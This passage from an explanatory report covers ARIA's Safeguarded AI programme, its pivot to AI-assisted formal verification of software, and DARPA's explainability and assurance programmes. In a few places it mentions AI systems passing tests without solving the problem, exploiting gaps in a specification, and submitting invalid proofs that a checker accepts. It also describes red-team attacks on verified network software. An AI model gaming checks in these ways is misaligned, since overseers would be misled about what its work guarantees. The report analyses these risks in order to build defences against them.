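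The checker can't verify whether 0.4 is the right probability or whether a backlog of 10 is the right limit. People have to judge both by reading the world model and the specification. ARIA also planned to monitor the system in operation for signs that the world model was wrong. Monitoring would help more with gradual changes than with sudden ones. In the example, if the true probability of a rise is 0.5, a run lasts 16 steps on average, which is too short to distinguish 0.5 from 0.4 reliably. A monitor would need data from many runs, and a fifth of them would end in a blackout.

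### Can a world model be accurate enough?

The most obvious objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and the backlog example shows why it matters.

They reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. Suppose a controller provably meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The controller then meets the specification in reality over n steps with probability at least

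(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 1,000, the guarantee is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The paper also suggests approving a controller only for a limited period, which makes sense because the guarantee soon becomes too weak to use. Finding ε is also a problem. Engineers can estimate it from past data for a power line, but they can hardly do so for a situation nobody has seen.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, since it would amount to a general AI. They suggest listing the things a person might do, without probabilities, and proving safety for all of them. Choosing that list is difficult. If it includes a pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, the only provably safe car may be one that hardly moves. Engineers can let the car move by leaving out some of the things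 pedestrians do, but then the proof doesn't cover those cases.

A second, less convincing reply is that AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can predict the world well enough to do so, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an AI needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the controller might encounter. The AI's predictions could also come from a network that nobody can interpret, and the gatekeeper needs a model that people can audit.

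Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to check. In the cruise-control study, the researchers could add friction to the equations and see that the guarantee no longer held, while an assumption hidden in a set of test drives would be harder to find. But explicit assumptions can still be wrong, and people may trust them more than they should because of a proof.

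### Can anyone define harm?

The other main objection is that harm is hard to specify precisely. Bad advice from a chatbot may injure someone months later through a chain of events that no formula anticipated, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Using a measurable substitute can also fail. A hospital scheduling system that must keep recorded complaints below a limit might do so by making complaints difficult to file. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as *Goodhart's law*, in which a measure that tracks what people care about may stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

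They also see serious problems with learning the specification from people's choices. Most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantities, fit several accounts of what people want, and the learned account is usually a neural network that nobody can interpret. A proof that a controller satisfies such a network would rely on a specification that is itself a black box.

Their best reply is that many useful specifications don't need a general definition of harm. Engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. The whole vehicle's safety may therefore be easier to specify than the correctness of its camera network. The proof must still include some account of how often and how badly that network errs, so part of the difficulty moves into the world model. Other specifications are simpler, such as that nobody can log into a computer without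 the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens.

The paper's examples show that the difficulty of writing a formal specification depends on the task. For translating a program into another language, the specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws. Researchers can already formalise this for some programs. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and for a medical AI it requires precise diagnoses based on a model of the human body. The robot and medical specifications are in ordinary language, and the paper doesn't show how to turn them into formulas a checker could use.

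Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what a system should do, and that better AI will help. An AI could propose specifications, criticise them or find cases in which two candidate specifications give different verdicts. The last use seems the safest, because people can judge a concrete case for themselves. The reply shows that guaranteed safe AI is no worse off than most other approaches in this respect, but it doesn't make harm easier to define.

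### The original technical areas and their money

ARIA gave each of the programme's three original areas a sceptical claim to disprove. The first was that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The second was that AI trained to provably meet such a specification couldn't compete economically, and the third was that nobody would use it even if it were competitive. The sums below are planned amounts from ARIA's calls for proposals and may differ from what ARIA spent.

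| Area (original numbering) | Task | First or only phase | Planned second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1, theory | A mathematical language for world models, specifications and certificates | Up to £3.5m | £1.9m |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3, platform | Software to store models and check proofs, with interfaces for experts | £14.2m | None |
| TA1.4, social questions | Ways to set acceptable risks and govern the technology | £3.4m | £1m |
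| TA2, machine learning | AI that writes models, finds proofs and trains controllers | £1m | £18m |
| TA3, applications | Test problems, then products for particular industries | £5.4m | £8.4m |

These amounts total £56.8 million, close to the programme's £59 million budget. The funding for the second applications phase is slightly uncertain, because ARIA's call lists £8.4 million in its summary and £8.2 million later.

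**Theory** came first because most of the plan depended on it. Engineers model power lines with differential equations, queues with random processes and software with logic. The new language was to combine all three, and it also had to handle neural networks with 100 million parameters without treating them as black boxes. ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards but lists 22 projects, many of them in *category theory*, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together.

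The platform was to turn this language into working software. ARIA planned to fund three to six teams for 27 to 30 months and to review after a year whether each should continue. All the software was to be open source, partly so that organisations that distrust each other could check the same certificates.

ARIA lists six teams working on social questions. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick studied how to combine people's conflicting safety preferences, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI worked on AI that follows the law. Other projects covered public deliberation and verifying an AI system without revealing private information.

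Machine learning was the largest item. After paying up to five teams to prepare proposals, ARIA intended to give £18 million to a single UK non-profit, which had to raise at least £3.6 million from other sources. ARIA excluded companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it doubted they could meet its standards for governance and security. It had reason to be strict, since a method for training AI to meet any specification would also work for harmful specifications.

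Work on **applications** began with nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. One Oxford project, SAGEflex, wrote safety specifications and test problems for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. Another used probabilistic models to check AI that manages business processes. The start-up HASH worked on pharmaceutical supply chains and, as ARIA reports, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

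ARIA's criteria for these applications avoided the hardest cases for a world model by requiring settled science, a system that was predictable in principle, and existing methods to serve as a baseline. Grids and supply chains fit these criteria reasonably well, but some other areas ARIA suggested, including weather prediction and long-term research planning, fit much less well. Even complete success on the grid would therefore have been weak evidence that a gatekeeper could work in an open environment. ARIA left out verified software because it thought the AI community already considered that possible and valuable.

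Dalrymple's largest ambition was for the demonstrations to persuade governments and AI companies to use the most advanced AI only inside gatekeepers until the world had defences against rogue systems. In his simplified game-theory model, each party could have reason to keep such an agreement if the wait was under 15 years and gatekept AI delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Those thresholds depend on the model's assumptions, and a demonstration on a power grid could not establish that rivals would cooperate.

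The schedule was tight even for the narrower goals. The theory teams were to deliver the finished language in September 2026, and the platform teams their software about a year later. Application teams would have had prototypes before then, but only three or four months with the finished tools before their products were due at the end of 2027. ARIA never tested that schedule, because it cancelled the £18 million award and the second phase of applications, together nearly half of the planned funding.

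## Why ARIA turned to verified software, and what it has delivered so far

ARIA stopped the £18 million machine-learning award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showed the same trend. Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the abilities that the award was meant to develop. It already seemed more likely than not that no applicant would win. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

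ARIA then dropped the second phase of applications. Nora Ammann became programme director and Dalrymple became technical adviser, posts they still hold. Agustín Martínez Suñé leads on science and technology. In May 2026 ARIA published a new thesis by Ammann, and on 20 May it opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects. By mid-October it had chosen eight projects, and it has committed £22 million to them. The call remains open to further teams.

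In the new thesis, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. Leading models improved faster than ARIA had expected, so it made less sense to pay for specialised ones. International agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The thesis cites measurements of AI progress for the first reason but no evidence for the second.

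The second reason did more to change the programme's purpose. ARIA had assumed that developers might not release high-risk models openly, and it now considers that assumption false. A gatekeeper protects the public only if people can't get the same AI without going through it. If they can, a successful demonstration on a power grid does little to reduce danger from AI used elsewhere.

The published sums are hard to reconcile. According to the thesis, ARIA moved the £18 million into tooling. The spending planned in the original calls, excluding the two cancelled items, comes to £30.4 million. Adding £18 million for tooling and £22 million for cybersecurity gives £70.4 million, but the programme's budget is still £59 million. Either the older areas cost much less than planned, or some of the £18 million is paying for the cybersecurity projects.

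### From AI controllers to software

The programme originally planned mainly to prove claims about AI controllers acting in a model of the world, such as that a grid controller would cause a blackout in fewer than 5% of runs. It now focuses on proving claims about software and hardware that AI helps to write and verify. A typical claim would be that a login program never admits anyone without valid credentials, whatever data an attacker sends it.

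The new kind of claim is easier to prove because a program runs on a processor that people designed, so nobody has to estimate how often faults occur or what a pedestrian might do. However, the designers' descriptions of the processor can be imprecise. ARIA notes that manufacturers typically specify a processor's behaviour in prose documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that emerge when two implementations disagree.

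ARIA also limits the claim to what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that send data to a system and make its code behave in unintended ways. This excludes attacks that trick staff into revealing passwords, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with a supplier's products or deduce secrets from physical signals such as power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so most of that cost would remain even if every proof succeeded.

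ARIA has kept the part of its original design in which an untrusted AI searches for a proof and a small checker decides whether to accept it. But the proof now constrains only the code, not the AI that wrote it, so a company could use the same model to write a verified firewall and to control a chemical plant without any guarantee. Controllers for energy, transport and medical devices remain on ARIA's list of later applications, but cybersecurity comes first. This reverses ARIA's earlier decision to leave verified software out of its applications.

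### A toolkit for many AI agents

The toolkit starts with the shared modelling language that ARIA's theory teams were already developing. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the basis of most modern databases.

The next part is a database that stores programs, specifications and proofs together. ARIA wants saving and proof-checking to be a single operation, which it calls a *proof-aware write*, whereas programmers normally save their code as text and test it later. Suppose the database contains a program for reading image files and a theorem that the program never writes outside its own memory. An AI agent that changes the program would have to supply a proof that the theorem still holds, or the database would reject the change. The database would recheck only what the change affected. Each agent would work on its own copy, so thousands could try different proofs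 without waiting for one another.

People would review what the checker can't, mainly specifications and assumptions. ARIA wants interfaces that find awkward cases for them. For example, if the specification requires that only authorised devices can join a network, the interface might show that a device keeps its old settings after losing authorisation. A reviewer could then decide whether to forbid that too. Organisations that receive a verified program would also need a way to confirm that the proof applies to the version they are installing. ARIA treats this as an open problem.

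Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use the toolkit to train their models. A model that learns to write code by passing tests may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. This is harder if the code must come with a proof that it meets a specification, because the proof has to cover every case, though a model could still exploit anything the specification leaves out.

### Eight-week sprints with an attack at the end

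ARIA's cybersecurity call set out eight-week cycles. In each cycle, a team spends six weeks building a component and proving its security. A separate group of attackers, the *red team*, then has one week to break it, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. ARIA expected each project to employ two to four people and spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, which is probably more than their salaries for those eight weeks.

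A proof covers only what its specification and assumptions cover, so it makes sense to attack verified software. One of ARIA's example targets is the control software for a private network built on WireGuard, a widely used encryption protocol. The software controls which other devices each device may contact. The builders would prove that, for any set of devices and any access policy, only authorised devices can find or reach a protected resource. This must remain true when a device is added, its keys change or its access is revoked. The builders would assume that the encryption works and that the device identities they receive are genuine. A red team could try to use a revoked device's old settings, or look for an assumption that doesn't hold in practice.

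A week is a short time to attack every team's system, although the attackers can watch the builders throughout the previous six weeks. Surviving these attacks is useful evidence, but weaker than surviving months of attempts would be. Outsiders will be able to keep looking for flaws because ARIA requires teams to publish all specifications and proofs, though the teams keep ownership of the code.

ARIA also suggests verifying the software that runs AI models, to stop one customer's data from leaking to another, and verifying proof checkers. A fault in a checker becomes more serious when AI agents submit millions of proofs, because an agent may find an invalid argument that the checker accepts.

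### The helicopter that attackers couldn't hack

ARIA's main precedent is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, who led the programme, is now ARIA's chief executive. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), an account by the programme's organisers, reports that professional attackers initially found serious weaknesses in every vehicle they tested. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the aircraft.

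The researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software and proved three properties:

- The software never misuses memory in the ways that many attacks depend on.
- It ignores every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- The motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the aircraft.

The attackers then had six weeks with the source code and design documents but failed to break in. The third property doesn't help if someone jams the radio, because the message never reaches the aircraft.

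The next test used seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Its developers had proved that the code meets its specification and can keep compartments from interfering with each other. On the quadcopter, one compartment held verified software for communicating with the ground, and another held an ordinary Linux system that processed camera images. Boeing set up an optionally piloted helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird, in a similar way.

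This time the attackers began with full administrator access to the Linux compartment. After six weeks they still couldn't get out of it or disrupt either vehicle. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter's computer during flight and destroyed the camera software, but the aircraft flew on normally. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

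These results are strong evidence that proofs can protect a real vehicle, but only within the limits of the tests. The programme assumed the hardware was correct and excluded physical attacks. Similar limits mattered for the CompCert compiler, another verified program. Random testing found faults that its proof of correctness didn't cover, in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware.

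Verification was also very expensive. Fisher and colleagues report these figures, from which the ratios follow:

| Verified program | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 |
| CertiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
| SHA-256/HMAC cryptography | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | not given |
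| RockSalt, which checks untrusted browser code | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | under 2 |

The proof took 11 of seL4's 13 person-years, or about two hours per line of code. The developers spent another nine person-years improving their tools. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) uses a higher estimate of 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, or about five hours per line. At either rate, verifying a program of a million lines would take more than a thousand person-years.

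### How far AI has reduced the cost

Early evidence came from a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, published in 2025 and cited in ARIA's call. General-purpose language models wrote a program and a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny does much of the proof search itself, while Lean requires more explicit proofs. In 2026 the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

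Much larger results followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

The libraries already had *fuzzing* tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it fails. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a memory error, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for a compiled program with 18,000 machine instructions was about 600,000 lines long, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs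 that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

In November, Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify part of libsignal, the software behind the Signal messaging app. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof in *AlphaProof Code*, while Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report over three million in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*. The proofs show, among other things, that the software authenticates messages and that stealing the current keys won't reveal past conversations. They apply to the compiled machine code, so a compiler error couldn't invalidate them. However, they cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library, as EconoTimes notes in *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

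The seL4 team produced 480,000 lines of proof in 11 person-years. At that rate, Claude's 180 million lines would have taken about 4,100 person-years and DeepMind's 6.5 million about 150. These figures overstate the saving, because AI may write much longer proofs than a person would and the absence of memory errors is a weaker property than seL4's full correctness. They also leave out the cost of computing. Even so, a proof clearly takes far less human effort than it used to.

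AI has also made it possible to verify existing code. Anthropic and DeepMind both verified code that other people had written without a proof in mind. Fisher and colleagues had advised engineers against this, because it is easier to design a program and its proof together. Verifying existing code matters because most critical software is already written, and few organisations will rewrite it.

Smaller teams are benefiting too. At the security company Trail of Bits, AI agents spent six months building tools to examine Miden, a specialised virtual machine. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library. The tools also exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds.

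Writing the right specification remains difficult. For example, a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy the zlib theorem. Engineers would need further theorems to show that the program compresses anything or uses the correct file format. DeepMind's proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which people have to trust. That is nearly three times the length of the seL4 kernel, though others can reuse the processor descriptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main constraint becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

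These results bear out Dalrymple's prediction for software, since general-purpose AI was proving large programs correct within a year of the cancelled award. They don't show that the same models can write an accurate world model of a power grid, which was another aim of the award.

### What ARIA has delivered

Most of the programme's results so far are theoretical work and preparatory studies. The position in early December 2026 was as follows:

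| Kind of output | Delivered | Still promised |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Papers by project leaders | A single definition of the shared modelling language |
| Software | A library of supply-chain processes | The open-source toolkit |
| Application studies | Interviews and mathematical models for pharmaceutical supply chains | AI products that companies have tested and can use |
| Cybersecurity | Funding for eight projects | Verified components, with public specifications and proofs |

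The theory teams were due to finish their language in September 2026. On 24 September, ARIA's *Funded projects* still called it an "intended output", a single document about as long as a dissertation. At least seven of the 22 theory projects had closed by then. Individual papers are appearing, including one from April 2026 by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a theory project. It concerns *Lyapunov functions*, which engineers use to prove that a system settles into a stable state, and how to combine such proofs for the parts of a larger system. This would be useful for a power grid, but a paper on one type of proof is much narrower than a language that covers circuits, software and neural networks.

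ARIA still says it is "building and testing" the software toolkit. The new thesis lists CatColab, a Topos Institute tool for building formal models together, as further reading rather than as a product of the programme.

The most developed application study is SAILS, HASH's pharmaceutical supply-chain project. The team interviewed people in the industry, then built its library and models and identified the most promising uses for AI. It is now working with companies to build and test products. This work is a reasonable basis for a later system, but it doesn't yet show that a mathematical guarantee can make a medicine supply chain safer or cheaper.

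The eight cybersecurity projects are the programme's main chance to produce verified systems before it ends. ARIA says their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Funding averages £2.75 million per project, near the bottom of the range in the call. Teams that started on schedule in September would have finished their first cycle by the end of October, but in early December ARIA's programme page still listed no red-team results. The projects have until the end of November 2027, which leaves time for six or seven more cycles.

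## What was adopted, and how much the public money changed

Safeguarded AI is still too young to have many users. The two DARPA programmes began in 2017 and both released software, so people have had years to adopt it. The public evidence is better on who maintained that software than on who used it.

### XAITK and the Pentagon's AI office

DARPA expected XAI's teams to contribute prototypes to a public collection. This became the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), which brings together the programme's code, papers and reports. Its maintained core is a package called xaitk-saliency, which Hu, Tunison and colleagues presented on behalf of the software company Kitware in *Xaitk-Saliency*. According to the XAITK project, the toolkit can draw saliency maps for tasks including image classification, image similarity, object detection and reinforcement learning.

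The developers prioritise methods that, like RISE, need only a model's inputs and outputs. XAITK explains that testers often have no access to a model's internals. The choice is sensible for testing, but it means the best-maintained software to come out of XAI produces post-hoc explanations. The Dallas team's probabilistic models and Oregon State's reward bars are outside the scope of a saliency package.

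XAITK found a second public customer in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The office's JATIC programme develops shared software for testing AI models, because military programmes had been building their own tools with little assurance that these would work together. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, XAITK moved there from the DARPA programme after a year's work on a first version. Kitware also supplies JATIC with a second toolkit, which alters images as real sensors and conditions might, and is exploring how to combine the two. A tester could blur a picture until the detector misses a truck, then use a saliency map to see what the detector responded to instead.

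In November 2024 Kitware (2024) announced a further $2.2 million for both toolkits, with wider adoption across the Department of Defense as one aim. The award was for one year, and it isn't clear who has paid for maintenance since, although the documentation was still online in August 2026. There are no public figures for military users or examples of a unit that rejected or repaired a model because of an XAITK map. The toolkit has reached people who build testing software, but there is no evidence that it has reached analysts like the one in DARPA's original example.

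### Where Assured Autonomy's tools went

Assured Autonomy's tools are available on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021), a website for researchers who work on cyber-physical systems. Registered users can draw a model of a system, run analysis tools on it and track versions. The tools come with documentation, video demonstrations and examples. The portal gives no usage figures.

There is less evidence of military use for Assured Autonomy's software than for XAITK. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* says the software had been released to researchers and that a release through the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's AI office at the time, was "planned". There is no public sign that the planned release happened. In May 2022 the Pentagon's office for operational testing had DARPA's summary of the programme on its website, which suggests interest but not use. The Army helped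 with the off-road vehicle trial, but that doesn't show that it kept the software afterwards.

One obstacle may be that buyers don't know what to do with the results. Ellis and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Army Research Laboratory, argued in 2023 that researchers still had to work out how the programme's methods fit into ordinary systems engineering. They also found no framework for comparing how thorough or effective assurance techniques are. An official buying a vehicle can't do much with a proof about one of its networks without knowing which tests the proof replaces.

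### Aviation standards for machine learning

A standard can spread a method much further than a website can, because manufacturers have a strong reason to follow it. In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. Established practice requires engineers to trace software back to the requirements it meets, which nobody can do for the weights of a neural network. The committee's standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, addresses this by setting objectives for data, training and verification.

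According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels, A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. These limits leave out much of what Assured Autonomy was for. DARPA wanted assurance that would continue as a system changed in service. Boeing's collision-avoidance network, which flew in 2021, was trained by reinforcement learning, which the committee has deferred to a second edition.

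The first edition of ED-324 is also late. Its target date moved from the end of 2025 to June 2026, and EUROCAE now gives 31 December 2026. One ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE (2026) still counted ED-324 among almost 150 standards under development.

Any influence from DARPA on this standard would most likely have come through Collins Aerospace, which led one of the Assured Autonomy teams. Collins and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, jointly studied how formal methods could help to certify machine learning, and reported the results in *IPC Project ForMuLA*. Their test case, which Collins also submitted to the verification competition, was a network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part. Cofer reports that EASA validated formal methods as an anticipated way to meet a set of important certification objectives, and he lists NNV and Marabou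 among suitable tools. According to EUROCAE, a Collins employee was also secretary of the standards group.

The people and tools clearly overlap, but Cofer doesn't credit Assured Autonomy with the work for EASA, and the committee's 2025 presentation doesn't mention DARPA. Other influences are better documented. EASA developed the idea of "learning assurance" in two projects with the company Daedalean, the first in 2020, and published the results. A later research project, MLEAP, examined whether training data are representative and how far a model's performance will carry over to new cases. EASA used MLEAP's early findings in official guidance and said the final report would support its rulemaking and its part in the standards group. The guidance on runtime assurance that Cofer cites dates from 2017, so Assured Autonomy, which DARPA announced in August of that year, can't have influenced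 it much.

Much of the regulation of AI in aviation was still unsettled in 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, recommends developing new AI-specific standards and certification processes. In September, EASA was moving towards AI requirements for particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

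### What DARPA thought was still missing

DARPA's later calls for proposals contain some of its frankest comments on what the earlier programmes left undone. They need to be read with some caution, because an agency starting a programme has a reason to stress what nobody can do yet.

DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) credits Assured Autonomy with verification tools, monitors, recovery strategies and a framework for assurance cases, but it also identifies two problems. First, engineers could find defects in a learned component faster than before, but they could repair them only by retraining, which might not remove the defect. For example, one round of retraining with extra images of the runway intersection made Boeing's TaxiNet worse overall. Second, a fallback keeps a vehicle safe but compromises its mission.

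As a remedy, ANSR proposed combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which works on explicit rules and facts. DARPA supported this approach by citing an experiment in which a system learned by reinforcement and expressed what it had learned as a small program. People could read the program and verify it with software, and the system avoided crashes in an environment it hadn't seen. ANSR therefore moved back towards inherently interpretable models, which only two of the eleven XAI teams had built.

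ANSR also employed many of the same researchers. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program* names eight organisations that were to develop its algorithms. At least six had worked on XAI or Assured Autonomy: UCLA, SRI International, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Vanderbilt and Collins. The programme was to start in computer games and finish with a live exercise in which an autonomous system would carry out a reconnaissance mission. DARPA does not appear to have published results from that exercise. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) lists budgets of $9.6 million, $14 million and $19 million for fiscal years 2023 to 2025 and $4 million for 2026. It attributes the fall to a change in how DARPA groups its projects and, probably, to ANSR nearing its end.

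Two years after ANSR's call, DARPA turned to the general-purpose models that had since become widespread. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the call for DARPA's AIQ programme, states that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and can't do "do not currently exist". AIQ's simplest task is to predict a model's results on some tests from its results on others. The prediction must be within 5% of the true value. If that means 5% of the model's score, a prediction between 76 and 84 would pass for a model that scores 80 out of 100. Harder tasks involve predicting performance on whole classes of problem and choosing the model that will do best on a given class.

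This is a much weaker guarantee than a proof that an aircraft stays on the runway, because a correct prediction that a model will fail one time in five doesn't identify which time. Such a prediction would still be useful, but even this has proved difficult. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract to check other teams' predictions against full-size models. After AIQ's first year, Shafto's *Combining theory and benchmarks* still described AI evaluation as offering "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". No results against the 5% target appear to be public.

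In February 2026 DARPA described a further programme, CLARA. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, lists "weak assurance" and "weak explainability" among the disadvantages of machine learning, almost five years after XAI ended. CLARA's teams must build systems whose answers come with automatic proofs and whose error rate is no higher than that of the best existing methods. Grosof also wants guardrails inside the models, "not tacked on outside", whereas Assured Autonomy's monitors sat outside the networks they checked.

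One of CLARA's technical problems is the size of probabilistic models. To give a probability to every combination of 600 true-or-false statements, a general model needs

2⁶⁰⁰, or more than 10¹⁸⁰, numbers.

If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only

60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440.

The saving depends on the groups being independent, or on some other structure with the same effect. The Dallas team relied on this kind of structure for its tractable models of cooking videos, so CLARA has returned to a problem on which XAI was already funding research in 2017.

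### Did DARPA build these fields or follow them?

Much of the important work came before the public funding. LIME appeared in 2016 and Reluplex in February 2017, but XAI's teams didn't start until May 2017. By 2015, other researchers were visualising the layers of image networks and learning short lists of readable rules. DARPA surveyed researchers for a year before it wrote the XAI call for proposals, so the programme resembled the work they were already doing.

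That survey makes it hard to tell what the programme caused. If an agency picks a subject because it is about to grow, the subject will grow whether or not the money helps. Publications on explainable AI could have increased tenfold after 2017 without DARPA causing any of the increase. Comparing the teams DARPA funded with the bidders it narrowly turned down would give better evidence, but would require the agency's records of how it ranked the bids.

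AI companies have since paid for much of the research on how neural networks work internally, including OpenAI's sparse transformers and Guide Labs' language model, both developed outside the DARPA programmes. In Britain, ARIA cancelled its £18 million machine-learning award largely because it expected general-purpose models from industry to gain the same abilities. Public funders rarely cancel an award because they think their money would probably make little difference.

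Network dissection has the clearest links to later research. The MIT team invented it without DARPA money, then extended it under an XAI contract. According to XAI's managers, later work in the programme applied dissection to image-generating networks and used it in a detector to pick out the most salient features. In 2022 MIT researchers, including David Bau, one of dissection's inventors, published a method that writes a short description of each unit instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. A year later OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of the units in GPT-2, an older language model. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have also moved from studying single units to studying *features*, patterns spread across many units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things.

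DARPA therefore funded the middle of this line of research but not its beginning. Like dissection, the later work at companies examined what a network's units do, but that similarity doesn't prove that it depended on XAI. Researchers studying language models would have had good reason to investigate this anyway.

XAI's managers are hardly neutral, but they have a reasonable case for saying that the programme "certainly acted as a catalyst" for research inside and outside it. XAI put computer scientists and psychologists on the same teams and paid for user studies on an unusual scale. Assured Autonomy gave researchers who had been working on small benchmark networks an aircraft, an off-road vehicle and an undersea vehicle. It also supported workshops and a verification competition that has continued beyond its early funding. Universities find such work hard to pay for from ordinary grants,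 and companies had little commercial reason to publish it. Many of the same organisations took part again in ANSR, which suggests that the two programmes helped to keep a research community together.

On the other hand, a community that keeps winning contracts from the same agency may depend on them to survive and have little effect outside them. The missing usage figures for the Assured Autonomy portal suggest this, because somebody would probably have publicised it if hundreds of engineers relied on the portal.

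The evidence supports giving DARPA more credit for experiments than for methods. Explanation methods and neural-network verifiers would very likely have developed without its funding, perhaps a little more slowly. It is harder to name another funder that would have paid in 2019 for a test that blocked a taxiing aircraft's camera to see whether the aircraft would stop.

### The budgets beside other AI spending

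AI budgets have grown so fast that comparing XAI's 2017 budget with a company's spending in 2026 would mostly measure that growth. The figures in each pair below therefore come from about the same time, although a US fiscal year starts three months before the calendar year.

| Year | Programme money | Compared with | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | XAI: $11.1m | All expenses of the AI company DeepMind: about $440m | 1 to 40 |
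| 2025 | ANSR: $19m | Maximum value of Pentagon contracts with four AI companies: $800m | 1 to 42 |
| 2026 | ARIA's cybersecurity projects: £22m | Extra money for the UK AI Security Institute: £120m | 1 to 5 |

The 2025 contracts came from the Chief Digital and AI Office, which also paid for XAITK. Forecast International reports that the office awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and equivalent contracts to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Only months earlier, it had given Kitware $2.2 million for two testing toolkits. The four contracts' combined value of $800 million is a ceiling, so the office may spend much less, and the contracts may run for more than one year. They buy prototypes for military use, while ANSR pays for basic research.

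The British figures also differ in purpose, because the AI Security Institute tests powerful models before their release, while ARIA's money pays for proofs. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced the institute's extra £120 million in October 2026, along with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The institute's extra money is about twice Safeguarded AI's entire £59 million budget, though the annual difference will be smaller if the institute spends it over several years.

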